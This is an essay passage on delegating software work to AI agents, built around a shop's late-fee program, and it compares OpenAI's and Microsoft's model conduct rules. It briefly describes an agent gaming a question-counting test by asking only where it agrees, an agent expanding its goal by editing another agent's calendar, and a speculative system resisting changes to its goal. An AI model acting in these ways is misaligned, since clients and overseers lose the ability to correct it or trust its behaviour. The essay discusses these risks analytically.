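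An acceptance test can still catch memorised answers. The owner can prepare fifteen sample hires, show the agent ten, and keep five for the acceptance test. A program that has only memorised the answers will fail on those five. The test won't catch a requirement the owner has forgotten, because that requirement will be missing from all fifteen samples.

### Reputation and the questions an agent asks

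An agent has no future customers to lose, although its developer does. In one respect, an AI model's reputation should be more informative than a programmer's, because many clients use the same model and each one's experience is relevant to the rest. But developers replace their models often, and experiments have found that the same model asks far fewer questions in some harnesses than in others. A good record may therefore apply only to a combination of model and harness that the next client isn't using.

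Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider another way to judge a system, based on an economic theory of job applicants. An employer who cannot observe ability can offer higher pay to people with a certain level of education. If studying is much harder for less able applicants, only the able ones will find it worthwhile, and their education will reveal their ability. Similarly, a system loses less when its client overrules it if the two share the same aims. Its willingness to ask for human input might reveal how well its aims match the client's.

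A capable system could defeat this test by asking often about matters where it already agrees with people and acting alone on the others, which would fool a client who only counted questions. The shop owner would learn more from one question about how to treat regular customers than from ten about the colour of the buttons. Even on important matters, an agent that doesn't ask may not have noticed the gap in the specification.

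### Learning from one job to the next

The programmer who built the late fees won't need to be told about Sundays again. An AI agent may need to be, depending on its memory. Many agents start each task with only their instructions and the files they can open, so the owner has to repeat the explanation or save it where the agent will read it.

Suppose explaining how the shop works takes 20 minutes per task, and writing a file of notes to replace the explanation takes three hours. After nine tasks, the file has saved as much time as it took to write. The carmaker's senders could lose the effort they had put into training an engineer when that engineer left, and the German financial firm did lose such effort in its billing project. A file of notes avoids that loss, and any number of agents can use it at once.

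Notes may go out of date, for instance if the shop starts opening on Sundays in summer. An agent that writes its own notes may also learn the wrong lesson. If the owner cancels a fee for a customer who was in hospital, the agent might record that the shop cancels fees on request. This kind of mistake would spread to every later task, but the owner can at least open the file and correct it, which isn't possible with a contractor's memory. If Naur was right, no file will contain everything an experienced programmer understands about a program.

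### When the instructions run out

Courts fill gaps in contracts with default rules, and AI developers now write something comparable for their models. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says one of its aims is for models to use "good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address" while remaining faithful to people's intentions and oversight.

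Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises how this should work. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their own applications within them, and users direct the work within both. Where these leave something open, a model should look for evidence of what people want in the conversation, its memories and other context, and follow applicable social and professional norms. This resembles the common legal rule of filling a gap with whatever the parties would have agreed. An agent that followed this approach would look up the shop's opening hours before deciding how to count days.

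Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. According to Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, models must work strictly within the bounds their operators request and must not expand their goals on their own. If a model passes work to other agents, those agents must observe limits at least as strict. THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) that a model must also fail a task rather than work around the rules.

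For example, the late-fee agent might find that the booking calendar, which another agent wrote, lists the shop as open on Christmas Day. An agent using its judgment might correct the calendar, because the fees depend on it and the owner would obviously want it to be right. An agent that isn't allowed to expand its goals would leave the calendar alone and report the fault. Correcting the calendar saves the owner some time if the agent is right. Reporting the fault leaves the owner to deal with it, but the agent can't break the calendar by misunderstanding it.

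Microsoft's approach is somewhat like a penalty default, because a client who wants an agent to do more has to say so, and a stopped task gives the client a reason to. It avoids one weakness of penalty defaults in contract law, since even a client who did not realise there was anything to disclose would notice that the agent had stopped before finishing.

A rule about stopping would not keep the agent from wrongly charging for Sundays, though, because doing so neither expands its goal nor works around a rule. The agent would complete the task with the wrong fee. Stopping protects a client only when the agent reaches a limit that somebody has set. Otherwise, the agent has to use its judgment or ask.

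OpenAI and Microsoft are also closer than this contrast makes them look. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a new principle in OpenAI's Model Spec that models should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them. Microsoft's draft likewise forbids models to resist correction or shutdown by authorised people. In a part of their argument that they call speculative, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider a much more capable system that might resist a change to its original goal. People might in effect have to buy it out, as they would a contractor who insists on the original contract. Both companies want to avoid this situation.

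It is too early to compare the two approaches by results. OpenAI has acknowledged that its current models do not fully follow the revised document, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), and Microsoft plans to use its code to guide development from 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, criticises many of OpenAI's new examples because several considerations all point to the same answer, so they do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases. This criticism is serious because the document relies on judgment. Avoiding a vase takes little judgment when there is plenty of room to walk around it, but more when the boxes contain medical equipment and time is short. A model that has seen only easy examples may have learned very little about the harder choice.

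### One long task or ten short ones

Clients can leave less to an agent's judgment by splitting a job into short tasks and specifying each one. Whether this saves them time depends on what they have to write and check.

Suppose a client could do a job alone in ten hours, and assume for now that the agent's price is negligible. Delegating is then worthwhile if specification, checking and rework together take the client less than ten hours. The table compares three ways of doing it, with invented numbers for the client's time in minutes.

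| | One ten-hour job | Ten one-hour tasks, shared background | Ten one-hour tasks, background repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining the background | 30 | 30 | 300 |
| Specifying the work | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| Checking | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| Expected rework | 180 | 30 | 30 |
| Joining the pieces | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 360 | 250 | 520 |

The figure of 180 minutes assumes that the long job goes wrong half the time and then takes six hours to fix. Each short task goes wrong one time in ten and takes half an hour to fix. The chance that all ten come back correct is only 35 per cent, but the client finds each mistake before any other work depends on it.

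If every agent can read a file of background notes, dividing the job saves the client nearly two hours. Without the file, the client explains the same background ten times, and the total rises to 8 hours and 40 minutes, which is still less than ten hours but much more than the six hours needed to delegate the job whole. On these figures, dividing the job without shared notes takes less time than delegating it whole only if the background takes less than about 12 minutes to explain.

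The result also depends on the agent's reliability. If short tasks stay as they are, delegating the whole job becomes the better choice once its chance of going wrong falls below about 19 per cent. Reliability is likely to vary with the kind of work. An agent might, for example, succeed at 80 per cent of jobs that mainly involve watching a program run, but only 30 per cent of jobs that involve writing complicated code.

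If the agent succeeded 80 per cent of the time, doing the ten-hour job in the table in one piece would take the client 252 minutes, almost the same as dividing it with shared notes. At 30 per cent, it would take 432 minutes. But a job that is difficult for an agent in one piece is likely to be difficult in ten, so the short tasks would probably need more rework too. The agent's price also isn't always negligible, and a client who pays for every attempt has to include the failed ones.

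### What the table leaves out

Short tasks have benefits that are hard to measure in minutes. A client who has to specify the late fees separately may realise that the fees need a limit, and can set one before an agent decides by default. An agent with a small job is also easier to restrict. One that works only on late fees needs no access to customers' card details, so a misunderstanding can do less harm. And because the client makes more of the decisions, less depends on whether the agent recognises which ones matter.

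Longer delegation also has benefits. An agent with the whole job already knows the opening hours from the booking calendar when it starts on the late fees. It can also notice that unlimited extensions clash with guaranteed reservations, which ten agents with one piece each might all miss. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that the parts of a task may not be separable, so that improving each one alone does not produce the best whole. The eight teams that built the FBI's Virtual Case File in parallel had this kind of trouble because a change to one part affected others.

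Dividing a job also forces the client to settle many details before seeing anything work, and the client may divide it badly. The shop owner might create one task for the booking screen and another for the stock list without realising that the hard part is what happens when the phone rings. Someone also has to be available each time a piece is finished, and Li and colleagues point out that clients may not be able to give continuous feedback during a long project. If the owner is at the counter all morning, ten short tasks could take several days, while an agent given the whole job could finish overnight.

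As a middle course, the owner could give one agent the whole job with all the background and have it stop at a few agreed points so the owner can check its work. This keeps the explanation in one place and still catches some mistakes early. It may not suit every model, since the two inexpensive ones in SWE-Clar did worse when they could keep questioning the client while they wrote the code. The best places to stop are just before mistakes become expensive, which for the shop would be just before the program sends its first bill.
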